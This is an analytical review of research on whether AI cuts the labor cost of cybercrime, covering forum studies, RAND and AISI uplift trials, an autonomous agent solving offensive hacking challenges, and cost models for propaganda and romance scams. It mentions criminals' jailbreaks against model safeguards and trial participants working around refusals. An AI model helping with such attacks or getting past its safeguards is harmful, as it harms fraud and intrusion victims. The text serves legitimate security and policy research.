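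The comparison with human labor can also overstate what AI saves attackers, because they already automate a good deal. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million company emails for passwords and other sensitive data. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100 but found about twice as many passwords with fewer false alarms. AI can therefore raise an attacker's costs for work that older software already does well. It saves the most where a person would otherwise have to read, write or make decisions. Carlini and colleagues expected falling prices to make more of these attacks profitable.

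The argument covers only criminals who want money and are short of time. National intelligence agencies already have the resources to tailor their attacks, so cheaper labor changes less for them.

### Organizations with weak defenses

Labor costs may also have been protecting companies that are not worth an attacker's time. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many firms depend on this protection without realizing it. They call these firms "trailing-edge organizations", which have old software, too few security staff and slow repairs. A UK government survey they cite found that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Neglecting security may have been a reasonable risk, since most of these firms were never seriously attacked.

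Murphy and Stone attribute this luck to a shortage of attackers. Most stages of an attack needed a skilled person, and many people with those skills could earn a comfortable living in legitimate software jobs. The risk of arrest discouraged others. They also cite the Conti ransomware group, which advertised for skilled staff. A criminal group that is hiring presumably has more work than its members can do, although one group's vacancies are weak evidence about a whole industry.

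They expect AI to weaken each of these limits. Attackers could hand much of the work to a model, and people with less training could take part. Investigators might also find it harder to identify attackers, whom they often trace through habits such as reused code and regular working hours. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) makes the same point about small and medium-sized businesses, which automated campaigns can target in bulk even if none would be worth attacking individually.

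None of this requires a new kind of attack. In March 2017 the developers of a widely used piece of web software announced a serious weakness and released a fix. The credit agency Equifax updated most of its systems within days but missed an old application. Attackers broke in two months later and took records on about 148 million Americans. An attacker with AI could look for thousands of similar oversights. However, the Equifax case illustrates weak defenses better than it illustrates how a shortage of labor limits criminals, because the US government attributed the theft to Chinese military hackers, who already had enough people.

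An attack can also do a lot of damage without earning much. Murphy and Stone note that the WannaCry ransomware, which spread through unpatched computers in 2017, caused more than $4 billion in losses but collected only about $250,000 in ransom. (They say its purpose remains unclear.) Attacks that become just profitable enough to attempt could therefore cost victims far more than they earn the attackers.

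Murphy and Stone accept that defenders can also use AI to write fixes, keep track of a company's machines and spot suspicious activity, and they expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage in detecting intruders eventually. But they don't think a shortage of fixes is what leaves weak firms exposed. Equifax had the fix and failed to install it everywhere. New tools also have to work with each company's old systems, which takes money and staff that these firms have been reluctant to commit.

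Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a more optimistic account of defense, based on simple probability. Suppose an attacker has to get past n independent layers of defense, such as a password check and a system that detects intruders, and each layer fails with probability p. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

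When this chance is small, it is roughly N × pⁿ. It grows in proportion to the number of attempts, and each added layer multiplies it by p. In one of Lohn's examples, each layer fails 43% of the time. Four more layers, even ones this weak, would offset a twentyfold increase in attempts, because 0.43⁴ is about 1/29.

Lohn finds something similar for attackers who learn from their mistakes. Suppose a target has 15 defenses that each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defenders catch 5% of attempts and repair their systems each time. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance of any breach stays below 5%. The calculation treats the defenses as independent, but in practice one stolen administrator's password might open several of them. Lohn presents the model as a way to build intuition, not as a forecast.

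The model suggests that the weakest assumption in the invoice example is that defenses stay unchanged, at least for organizations that respond. A bank can add layers of defense and monitor them. The firms that Murphy and Stone describe are the least likely to do so, which implies that cheaper attacks would shift harm toward them.

Murphy and Stone also consider whether such firms could wait and invest after an attack, as many do now. They argue that if attacks increased across the economy, the firms would all compete for the same scarce specialists, and updating old systems could take years. Much of the damage would also fall on customers, whose losses don't appear in the firms' accounts.

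Another objection is that attackers have held back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as more people join in, and that attackers can't always predict the damage. The group accused of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

Their argument depends on why attackers left these firms alone. If there were too few skilled people to attack them all, AI removes that obstacle, but a cheaper break-in would change much less if the firms had little that a criminal could turn into money.

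## The case that attacker labor is not what limits cybercrime

Suppose a gang steals 10,000 bank passwords a month but can empty only 100 accounts. If an AI model doubled the number of stolen passwords, the gang could still empty only 100 accounts. The step with the least capacity limits how many crimes can be completed. People who think attacker labor doesn't limit cybercrime believe that most cybercrime works like this, and that AI mainly speeds up steps that already have spare capacity.

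Much of the evidence for this view comes from the 2026 Cambridge forum study. Researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde read what members of cybercrime forums had written about AI since the release of ChatGPT, and advised governments and companies not to panic.

### Work that criminals had already automated

Most cybercrime is volume crime, which people commit in large numbers by similar methods. Few offenders write their own software. Cybercrime forums have a busy trade in pre-made scripts, which their makers sell at first and give away once they work less well. Someone who wants to knock a website offline can rent the attack from a "booter" service without touching any code.

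A model that writes an attack script in a minute saves almost no time for someone who would otherwise have downloaded one, and it may slow that person down if the script has errors.

Public descriptions of cybercrime make the technical work seem more important than it is. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that people describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated and have incentives to describe ordinary ones this way. For example, a company looks less careless if the attacker who broke in was highly skilled. Anyone who believes these descriptions will expect a tool that supplies technical skill to produce a lot more crime.

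### How a cybercrime grows and stalls

If technical skill seldom limits cybercrime, something else must. The forum researchers drew on *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021), which models a criminal gang as a small technology company. The model covers what infrastructure makes a crime possible, what keeps newcomers out, how the crime can expand, what gets in the way, why defenders fail to stop it and what finally ends its growth.

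In one money-making scheme on the forums, for example, members build low-quality websites, push them up Google's search rankings and collect advertising revenue from the visitors. The scheme is possible because search engines send visitors and advertisers pay for them. The barrier to entry is low because a beginner needs only a website template and some text. To expand, an operator uses the same template for hundreds of pages. The bottleneck is the ranking, because Google demotes pages that look mass-produced. Growth ends in saturation, when so many sites compete for the same visitors that another one earns very little.

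Language models made the text much cheaper. Forum members were already complaining in 2024 that revenue was falling, partly because Google had begun to answer questions with its own AI summaries. Many responded by publishing more pages to make up for earning less from each. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 operators share $1 million a month in advertising revenue, or $1,000 each. If AI lets all of them publish ten times as many pages and the number of visitors stays the same, each operator's criminal income is still $1,000 a month, although search engine users have more junk to wade through.

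Gangs also find it hard to invest. As the researchers explained on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, a malware gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits. This is one reason to expect criminals to be slow to adopt new technology that needs a lot of development, though they can easily afford a monthly chatbot subscription.

Under the model, labor can still keep newcomers out of a crime or stop the crime from expanding. In either case, AI would help the crime grow until it reached its next limit. Predicting the effect of AI therefore requires knowing what limits each crime.

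### What forum members wrote about AI

The forum researchers began with two scenarios. In the more extreme one, which they named the Stand-Alone Complex after an idea in the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, AI agents do most of the work of a whole gang, so one person can run a criminal business from a kit. In the milder one, which they named Vibercrime after "vibe coding" (describing software in ordinary language and letting AI write it), criminals use AI for some programming and administration. More beginners join in and a skilled coder can look after more projects, but the criminal businesses stay much the same.

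To see which was happening, the researchers searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 10, 2025. Software sorted these by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other threads.

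The way the researchers chose threads affected what they saw. The language model flagged fewer than 3% of the threads, and about a fifth of those had nothing to do with the subject. The threads it picked were longer and more detailed, and on their own would have suggested that coding with AI was common on the forums. The random samples turned up uses of AI that were more common but that the model's selection missed. Striking anecdotes about AI-assisted hacking may mislead in the same way, since criminals who use old scripts rarely make the news.

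Beginners gained little from AI. Until late 2024, sellers advertised "dark AI" chatbots that they said would help with any crime. Many forum members asked for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using these products to learn hacking or build working tools. People who said they had developed one of the best-known products admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Beginners who tried ordinary models often couldn't spot mistakes in the generated code. Many also wanted to join a group of hackers as much as they wanted instruction, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for a group.

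Skilled users found AI more useful, mostly for routine programming. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. This saved real labor, but most of the success stories came from people's legitimate jobs and hobbies. The researchers found no credible account of a member using a language model to discover a new software weakness or meaningfully improve malicious code.

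The most enthusiastic adopters were people running get-rich-quick schemes and minor frauds. They used AI to write blogs and e-books, create images for cryptocurrency scams and chat with the targets of romance fraud. Bot operators used it to make fake social media accounts behave more like people. These schemes earn so little per page or per victim that they depended on automation long before language models. They still took a lot of work. Members described copying text back and forth, editing it to sound human and introducing automated posts gradually so platforms wouldn't ban their accounts.

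The researchers later added data up to July 10, 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January, forum members had taken up Claude for programming much as the software industry had, though beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. A new kind of post also became common, in which someone announced finished AI-assisted software and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. These posts are better evidence about bottlenecks than a count of AI users, because they show that programming had become easier and these people were now stuck on finding paying customers.

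### Collecting the money

Stealing from a bank account is harder than getting its password. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from a US rule that guarantees bank customers their money back after a password theft. The customer can dispute any transfer a thief makes with a stolen password, and the bank can reverse it. The thief therefore needs a money mule, often someone who has answered a fake job advertisement.

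Suppose the thief sends $3,000 from the victim's account to the mule's. The mule withdraws it, keeps a commission and forwards the rest by an irreversible method. When the bank discovers the theft, it takes the full amount back from the mule's account. The victim has lost nothing, and the mule owes money that has already gone abroad. Florêncio and Herley write in *Phishing and Money Mules* that the thief has really stolen from the mule. They conclude that thieves are short of mules, not passwords.

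AI could help recruit mules by writing job advertisements and answering applicants, but it can't stop a bank from freezing a mule's account, and a mule who has lost $3,000 is unlikely to accept another transfer. These papers, however, describe bank fraud from before cryptocurrency was widely used. A ransomware gang can demand cryptocurrency directly from the victim, so it needs no mule, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Collecting the money therefore limits ransomware gangs less than it limited password thieves in 2011.

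### Finding victims who pay

Florêncio and Herley also explain why most possible attacks never happen. A criminal who attacks a million people in the same way depends on the total yield. Security experts often say that a person's defenses are only as strong as their weakest link, which makes sense when an attacker is determined to get into that one person's account. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* concludes that many attacks can't be made profitable even when plenty of profitable targets exist, because finding those targets costs more than they are worth. A mass attacker therefore needs an attack that scales or, as Herley adds, an efficient way to pick out the people worth attacking.

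Good victims are especially hard to pick out when they are rare. An attacker has to study many successful attacks to learn what good victims have in common, but can't profitably find many victims without already knowing what to look for.

This argument is partly about labor, so AI could weaken it. In the earlier example of passwords that are dogs' names, suppose that finding out a name takes $5 worth of work, one customer in 1,000 has such a password, and each of those accounts yields $1,000. The average return is $1 per customer, so the attacker would lose $4 on each and doesn't bother. If AI can find each name for 10 cents, the attacker makes 90 cents per customer and the attack becomes worthwhile.

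If the gang's mules are idle and can empty 100 accounts a month, AI leads to 100 new thefts a month. If ordinary phishing already supplies more passwords than the mules can use, AI leads to none. The same research therefore supports the worry about cheaper attacks if the cost of finding victims is the tighter limit, and the doubts about it if the capacity to collect from them is.

AI may also be reducing the number of potential victims. On the forums, romance scammers complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots for companionship, and that the rest had become more suspicious of automated messages. One member advised a seller of sexual content to stress that the woman in it was real and to charge more. If others follow that advice, automated conversation will have made human labor more valuable in at least one part of the market.

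### Running the business

A criminal service needs someone to answer customers, handle payments and keep the servers running. According to the forum researchers, these organizational skills matter more to success than programming. AI companies are working hard to automate the same skills for legitimate businesses, so AI could relieve this bottleneck.

Some evidence suggests that tedious maintenance work does hold criminals back. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier and colleagues, describes an industry that relies on poorly paid contractors for this work. Some of them burn out, and services close when they do. An AI agent that restarts servers and answers complaints all night would save this labor, and it could affect crime more than a model that writes clever malware.

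Accounts and hosting are harder for AI to supply. Bot operators need accounts that platforms won't ban and internet connections that look like those of ordinary households. AI can make a bot's behavior more convincing and produce fake photographs for identity checks, but it can't supply phones or internet addresses, which cost money, and platforms keep improving their detection. In the first half of 2026, forum members talked noticeably more about farms of mobile phones and services that route traffic through home connections. This would be expected if text had become easy to produce and equipment had become the constraint, though the posts alone can't establish the cause.

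AI could raise or lower the risk of arrest. It might make attackers harder to identify, as Murphy and Stone warned. But a criminal who relies on a company's chatbot leaves records with that company, and the forum researchers point out that the police could use them. Each additional attack also gives investigators another chance to find a mistake.

### What the forums leave out

The Cambridge archive covers forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about closed groups. Lusthaus (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, describes organizations that resemble companies, with coders, managers and people who protect them from the authorities. The ransomware groups DarkSide and REvil were organized this way. A group with established ways of collecting ransoms has already solved the problems that defeat most forum members, and might have more targets than its members can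 attack. The forum researchers themselves suspected that more professional operations carried out most AI-assisted fraud against companies. Their data also cannot show what government hackers do.

People who profit from AI may also keep quiet about it. The researchers reply that successful methods usually leak, and that by now somebody would be selling tools or guides based on them. This argument is reasonable for methods that someone can package and sell, such as a script, but less convincing for an employee who does twice as much work with the same chatbot everyone else has.

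Safeguards make the findings about beginners harder to interpret. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) usually stopped working within days. The researchers concluded that these obstacles were troublesome and expensive enough to prevent some abuse from growing. If so, beginners may have gained little because AI companies blocked them, and they might gain much more from an unrestricted model of the same quality. The study would then be evidence that safeguards work, and weaker evidence that AI labor is of no use to criminals.

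The results also changed over time. In the data up to 2025, the researchers saw almost no discussion of AI agents running the logistics of a criminal business, but by mid-2026 they saw some, mostly about dull administrative tasks and bots. They had first concluded that there was no evidence of major disruption to the cybercrime ecosystem. After adding the 2026 data, they limited that conclusion to the "hacking" side and wrote that automation of phishing messages, fake images, server administration and bot farming had been a far larger development. The data end four months before the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, and before the release of the strongest current models.

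The forum study gives good evidence that a shortage of programming skill does not limit most of the crime on open forums. It gives much less support to the broader claim that no kind of labor limits it, because persuading victims, running servers and managing fake accounts all take hours of labor that AI can now save.

A similar difficulty arises when the researchers suggest that AI's biggest effect on cybercrime may come through layoffs, if programmers who lose their jobs turn to fraud. Murphy and Stone likewise thought that well-paid legitimate work had kept skilled people out of crime. But if the forums are already full of people with working software and no customers, unemployed programmers would mostly join them. They would make cybercrime much worse only if profitable crimes were going uncommitted for lack of people with the time and skill.

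## Whether controlled trials detect saved time

Several recent controlled trials recorded how long people took, and few found that AI made a clear difference. It is reasonable to treat this as evidence that AI does not save attackers much work, but how strong the evidence is depends on whether the trials could have detected a large saving.

### The RAND hacking trial

The most relevant trial for cybercrime is the one RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) from September 2025 to January 2026. It tested 157 people below the level of expert hackers, including novices and more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Aguirre and colleagues gave them eight hours to work on challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The challenges formed three complete attack chains.

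Half the participants used leading models as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control groups had no AI access, so the measured uplift includes any benefit that an older, weaker chatbot would also have provided.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, as expected with so few people. If a trial divides 80 novices evenly between two groups, the margin of error on the difference in completion rates can be as large as plus or minus 22 points. A measured gain of 18 points could then be due to chance, or the true gain could be twice as large.

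Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. Completion rates for a whole chain would mostly not reflect this early gain. But it could affect how many people become attackers, since a beginner who gets past the first obstacle may not give up. The researchers advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

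Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Taken at face value, AI cut the time by about 55% for novices and 29% for technical participants, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The models' safeguards used up some of the time saved. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-ups. An attacker with an unrestricted model of the same quality would presumably save more time.

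### Why finishing times mislead

Random assignment balances the groups at the start of a trial, but AI may change which participants finish the task. Comparing only the finishers' times can therefore hide even a very large time saving.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a trial gives novices eight hours to complete a task. Working alone, they would need from 0 to 32 hours, spread evenly over that range, and AI halves everyone's time.

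| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed if nobody had to stop | 0 to 32 hours | 0 to 16 hours |
| Share who finish within eight hours | 25% | 50% |
| Average time of those who finish | 4 hours | 4 hours |

In a trial with a time limit, AI could make every novice work twice as fast without changing the average time among those who finish. The finishers with AI would include slower people who would have run out of time without it, and their longer times would offset the time saved by the others. The saved labor would then appear only as a higher completion rate.

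Comparing only the participants who finish can also overstate the time saved. A model might give some participants a working answer in the first hour and mislead the rest so that they don't finish before the session ends. The finishers would look extremely fast even if the average participant gained nothing. In the RAND trial, however, more novices finished the easiest chain with AI than without it, so the 2.2-fold figure may well be too low. This is only a guess, because the difference in completion could be due to chance.

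The time limit is a bigger problem on hard tasks. Suppose a chain takes a novice 60 hours alone and 15 hours with a chatbot. AI has removed three-quarters of the work, but nobody in either group finishes within the eight-hour limit, so the researchers have no finishing times to compare. Near-universal failure on the harder RAND chains is therefore compatible with a saving like this or with none at all.

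Comparing only a few people also makes the estimate of saved time imprecise. Researchers start with 157 participants, separate them by skill, divide each skill group in two and discard everyone who didn't finish. Suppose that leaves ten novices with AI and ten without, and that two-thirds of people take between a third and three times the typical time. If the group with AI is 2.2 times faster, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 0.8 to 6.2, so the model might slow people down slightly or make them six times faster.

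### Time and effort in the biology trials

A standard way to handle time limits is to keep unfinished attempts in the analysis and count the time spent on them so far. Hong and colleagues did this in their eight-week laboratory trial of novices. Their measure is roughly the average number of days before a participant succeeded, counting people who never succeeded as if they had succeeded on the last day.

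| Task | Succeeded, internet only | Succeeded, with AI | Average days, internet only | Average days, with AI | Days available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 39.3 | 33.3 | 53 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 41.8 | 42.2 | 44 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 37.0 | 35.6 | 39 |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 51.9 | 52.0 | 53 |

The clearest time difference was in cell culture, the task of keeping human cells alive and growing. It was the only core task that most of the internet group could complete. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the six-day difference in time was significant (p = 0.02). Half of the internet group had succeeded after about 45 days, and half of the AI group after about 31. The median number of attempts was four in the internet group and three in the AI group.

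The average also falls when more people succeed, so the six days are not what a typical finisher saved. The six time comparisons, which include pipetting, RNA measurement and the core sequence as a whole, were also exploratory. If AI had no effect on any of these comparisons and they were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about 11%.

The same method had almost no ability to detect time saved on the core sequence as a whole. Only five people in the internet group completed it. If each had finished ten days sooner, the group's average would have fallen by about 0.7 days, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.4 days on the difference between the groups. The averages of 51.9 and 52.0 days are nearly identical because so few people finished, so they are not good evidence that AI saved no time.

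Hong and colleagues measured effort as well. Participants filled in a standard workload questionnaire, and the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. That is weak evidence about labor, because everyone had the same four-hour sessions at hourly pay, and working more efficiently didn't shorten the day. (There was a bonus for completing the protocol.)

Timing the wrong step can make AI look more useful than it is. In molecular cloning, participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group. But the two groups were about equally likely to request the correct materials, because the models often gave the AI group wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

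A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory recorded less about time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees with no laboratory experience who tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The work took about three days. Three people with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one person without it. (The paper is inconsistent about whether two or three of the internet-only group had succeeded after a second attempt.) The researchers reported success by day and by attempt, but not the hours people worked. Some users complained that the model's long answers slowed them down.

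Trials can easily miss labor savings if researchers follow the pilot's advice on choosing tasks. The paper recommends a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, which leaves room for the completion rate to rise. This makes sense for detecting a new capability, but it steers researchers away from known attacks, where the main benefit of AI would be less work. The paper also suggests constraints such as a short time limit, which could make some of the saved time show up as a difference in completion rates.

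The largest effects come from tasks that people do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of questions and problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. In the control condition, novices could search the internet without AI summaries. Novices were about four times as accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Experts had also attempted four of the sets using the internet, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

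To learn when AI helps and when it stops helping, Zhang and colleagues had participants run a timer and record their best guess at regular intervals. These guesses could show labor savings that final accuracy does not, but the study's main result is accuracy.

They also found that the models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On those questions, a novice who submitted the model's answer unchanged would have done better with almost no work. The hours that assisted novices spent would therefore overstate how much human labor the task still needs.

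AISI found a similarly large effect on written plans. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, compared with using only the internet. This result doesn't measure how long the writing took.

### Baselines and models that keep changing

Even a trial that measures time well covers only one model and one comparison. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people in mid-2025, who worried about how quickly both go out of date.

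A control group always has some technology. One interviewee cited studies of Copilot, an AI tool that helps programmers write code. Programmers already had software that completed their lines of code before Copilot, so its measured benefit depends on whether the control group may use that software. Interviewees therefore recommended that researchers state which existing tool or way of working the AI replaces. Many criminals would otherwise use a ready-made script, so a model would save them little work.

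A control group without any AI becomes less realistic as AI becomes part of ordinary tools. But comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large, gradual change, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each new model cuts the labor for an attack by 20% relative to the last. A trial with a small sample could easily miss each reduction, but after ten such models, an attack that used to take 100 hours would take about 11.

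Models can also change during a trial. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that what appeared to be the same model had begun refusing more requests, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as they came out, including GPT-5 around the sixth week. This is realistic, but the result averages over several models, and people who worked on a task early had weaker help than those who did so later.

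People's skill with AI changes too. One interviewee expected that a complete beginner might gain little from a model at first but succeed after six months of learning to use it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Researchers can't easily repeat a trial to keep up with these changes, because each repetition needs new participants.

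An interviewee complained that the reports AI companies publish with new models often don't make clear whether trial participants had a day or a week. Without knowing the time limit, readers can't judge how much time AI might have saved despite a null result.

### What a null result rules out

A trial can rule out some large effects even when it finds no significant difference. Hong and colleagues combined all five laboratory tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). This is fairly good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not triple novices' success rates at such work, but it does not set a similar limit on how much time they saved.

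The main result, on the full core sequence, rules out much less. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

In the RAND trial, the failures on the harder chains are more informative than the nonsignificant differences on the easiest one. They show that 2025 chatbots did not enable people like the participants to complete such attacks reliably within eight hours. But they leave open how much work remained when time ran out, and whether someone with a week would have finished sooner with AI.

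These results provide little evidence about skilled attackers, for whom saving labor matters most. Most novices in these trials could not complete the hardest tasks. Experts might save more time than novices because they can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, or less because they already work quickly and have good tools. RAND's technical participants seemed to gain less speed than its novices, but they were not expert attackers, and the difference may be noise.

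Competitions include more skilled people, though they lack random assignment. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest, 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams did not use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others, and that the advantage in solve rates was greatest among lower-ranked teams. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams in the same contest and weaker results for less skilled ones. The two accounts may rest on different measures. Teams that enter with AI agents may also differ from other teams in skill and motivation, so the contest can't establish how much labor the agents saved.

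The RAND trial's largest gap is that no group used an autonomous agent. Participants had to read a chatbot's suggestions and carry out the attack themselves. A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The instructions required no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

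The agent provides capability uplift to a novice who could not complete the harder challenges at all. It would also save more than 95% of the labor for an expert who could complete one in, say, 20 hours, even if the expert watched it the whole time. Neither effect could have appeared in a trial of chatbots that ended a few months earlier.

The follow-up had no human comparison group, so it can't give a precise estimate of the time saved. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target, so some runs could have taken less time and money than a fresh attack would. But the contrast with the people, most of whom had failed after eight hours, is too large for this alone to explain.

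How far an agent gets also depends on how much computing its user buys. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with seven. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget by the same factor, the agents advanced by roughly the same amount, with no sign of leveling off. An attacker may therefore be able to buy computing to replace work that would have taken a trial participant hours.

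These agents faced computers that nobody was defending. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need defenders who can detect an attack and respond to it. The RAND participants faced no such defenders either, so neither set of times includes any time spent getting past them.

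## How much attacker labor AI replaces

Researchers can also estimate saved labor without a trial by comparing what a job costs with and without AI. Musser (2023) did this for social media propaganda in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. The paper's prices are long out of date, but its formulas fit any job in which a person checks a model's output.

### Writing propaganda

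Suppose a propagandist pays people to write short posts. If w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, then

cost of a post written by a person = w ÷ L

With a language model, the same employee asks for drafts, reads them and posts the good ones. The cost now depends on three more quantities:

- α is the number of drafts a person can request and check in the time it takes to write one post.
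- IC is the inference cost, the price of running the model to produce one draft.
- p is the share of drafts that are good enough to post, perhaps after a light edit.

An employee checks αL drafts an hour, so each draft costs w ÷ (αL) in wages plus IC in computing. On average it takes 1 ÷ p drafts to get a usable one, so

cost of a post drafted by AI = (w ÷ (αL) + IC) ÷ p

Musser took w and L from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations such as the Internet Research Agency, and α from studies of programmers using AI. At the midpoints of these ranges, w is $5.47, L is 15, α is 6 and IC is about $0.01. A post written by a person then costs w ÷ L, or about $0.36. Checking an AI draft costs w ÷ (α × L), or about $0.06. Adding the computing cost, IC, brings that to about $0.07. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs about $0.14.

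| How the post is produced | Cost per usable post | Human time per usable post |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | $0.36 | 240 seconds |
| AI drafts it, 25% of drafts usable | $0.28 | 160 seconds |
| AI drafts it, 50% usable | $0.14 | 80 seconds |
| AI drafts it, 75% usable | $0.09 | 53 seconds |
| AI drafts it, all usable | $0.07 | 40 seconds |

A model that is usable only one time in four can still pay because rejecting a bad draft is quick. Reading four drafts takes 160 seconds, and writing one post takes 240. Rearranging the formulas shows that AI saves money when

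p > 1 ÷ α + (IC × L) ÷ w

which is about 0.19 at the midpoints. Musser also drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges. The average threshold was 0.25, and 95% of the results fell between 0.12 and 0.51. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about α. If checking a draft is only twice as fast as writing a post, more than half the drafts have to be usable.

Labor remains the main cost even with AI, since wages account for about 6 of the 7 cents spent on each draft. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 14 cents, and free computing would lower that only to 12. Posting every draft unread would lower it to 2 cents, but half the published posts would be bad. Musser thought this might suit a campaign meant only to distract people, but expected most campaigns in 2023 to keep a human reviewer. By this reasoning, a model good enough to work without a reviewer lowers an attacker's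 costs much more than a cheaper model does.

AI companies can offset some of the labor saving by blocking accounts. Musser assumed that a worker would need half an hour to two hours to get around a block. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, with half the drafts usable, about one block per 60 drafts would cancel the saving. But a propagandist could switch to an open model, which nobody can monitor in this way, and would lose little from being blocked if the open model worked nearly as well.

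The formulas cover only the writing. Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts may cost more than producing the content, as Kapoor and colleagues also expected. If writing were a fifth of a campaign's budget, cutting its cost from 36 cents to 14 cents would reduce the whole budget by only about 12%. Nearly all of this reduction is saved labor rather than a new ability, because propagandists could already write posts. The exception is fluent writing in a language that the staff speak badly, which Musser left out of the calculation.

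### Building trust in romance scams

Romance-baiting takes much more conversation than propaganda does. A scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficking victims do much of the typing. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

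Workers begin by messaging large numbers of strangers and dropping those who seem poor or suspicious. They then build trust with the rest, following a playbook and often pasting in scripted lines. Once a victim trusts them, they hand the conversation to senior staff, who get the victim's money. The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology. Other compounds may divide the work differently.

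All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward described using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Some operations were testing whether one worker could use a model to talk to several victims at once. Nobody reported that a model was handling the whole trust-building stage.

In a division of 300 people, the 87% who handle conversations would number 261. If AI let each of them handle three times as many conversations (an invented figure), 87 people could do the same work. With the 39 others, the division would need 126 people, a reduction of 58%. If AI handled all the conversations, only the 39 would remain, and perhaps fewer, since some of them supervise the rest.

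Insiders said this had not happened because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for a model. That is possible under Musser's inequality because (IC × L) ÷ w becomes large when wages are very low, so computing is no longer a minor expense. With the other midpoints unchanged, AI drafts would never pay for themselves at a wage below about 18 cents an hour. But forced labor also requires spending on guards and dormitories, and it carries the risk of a police raid. Gressel and colleagues expect falling model prices and pressure on the compounds to push syndicates toward automation.

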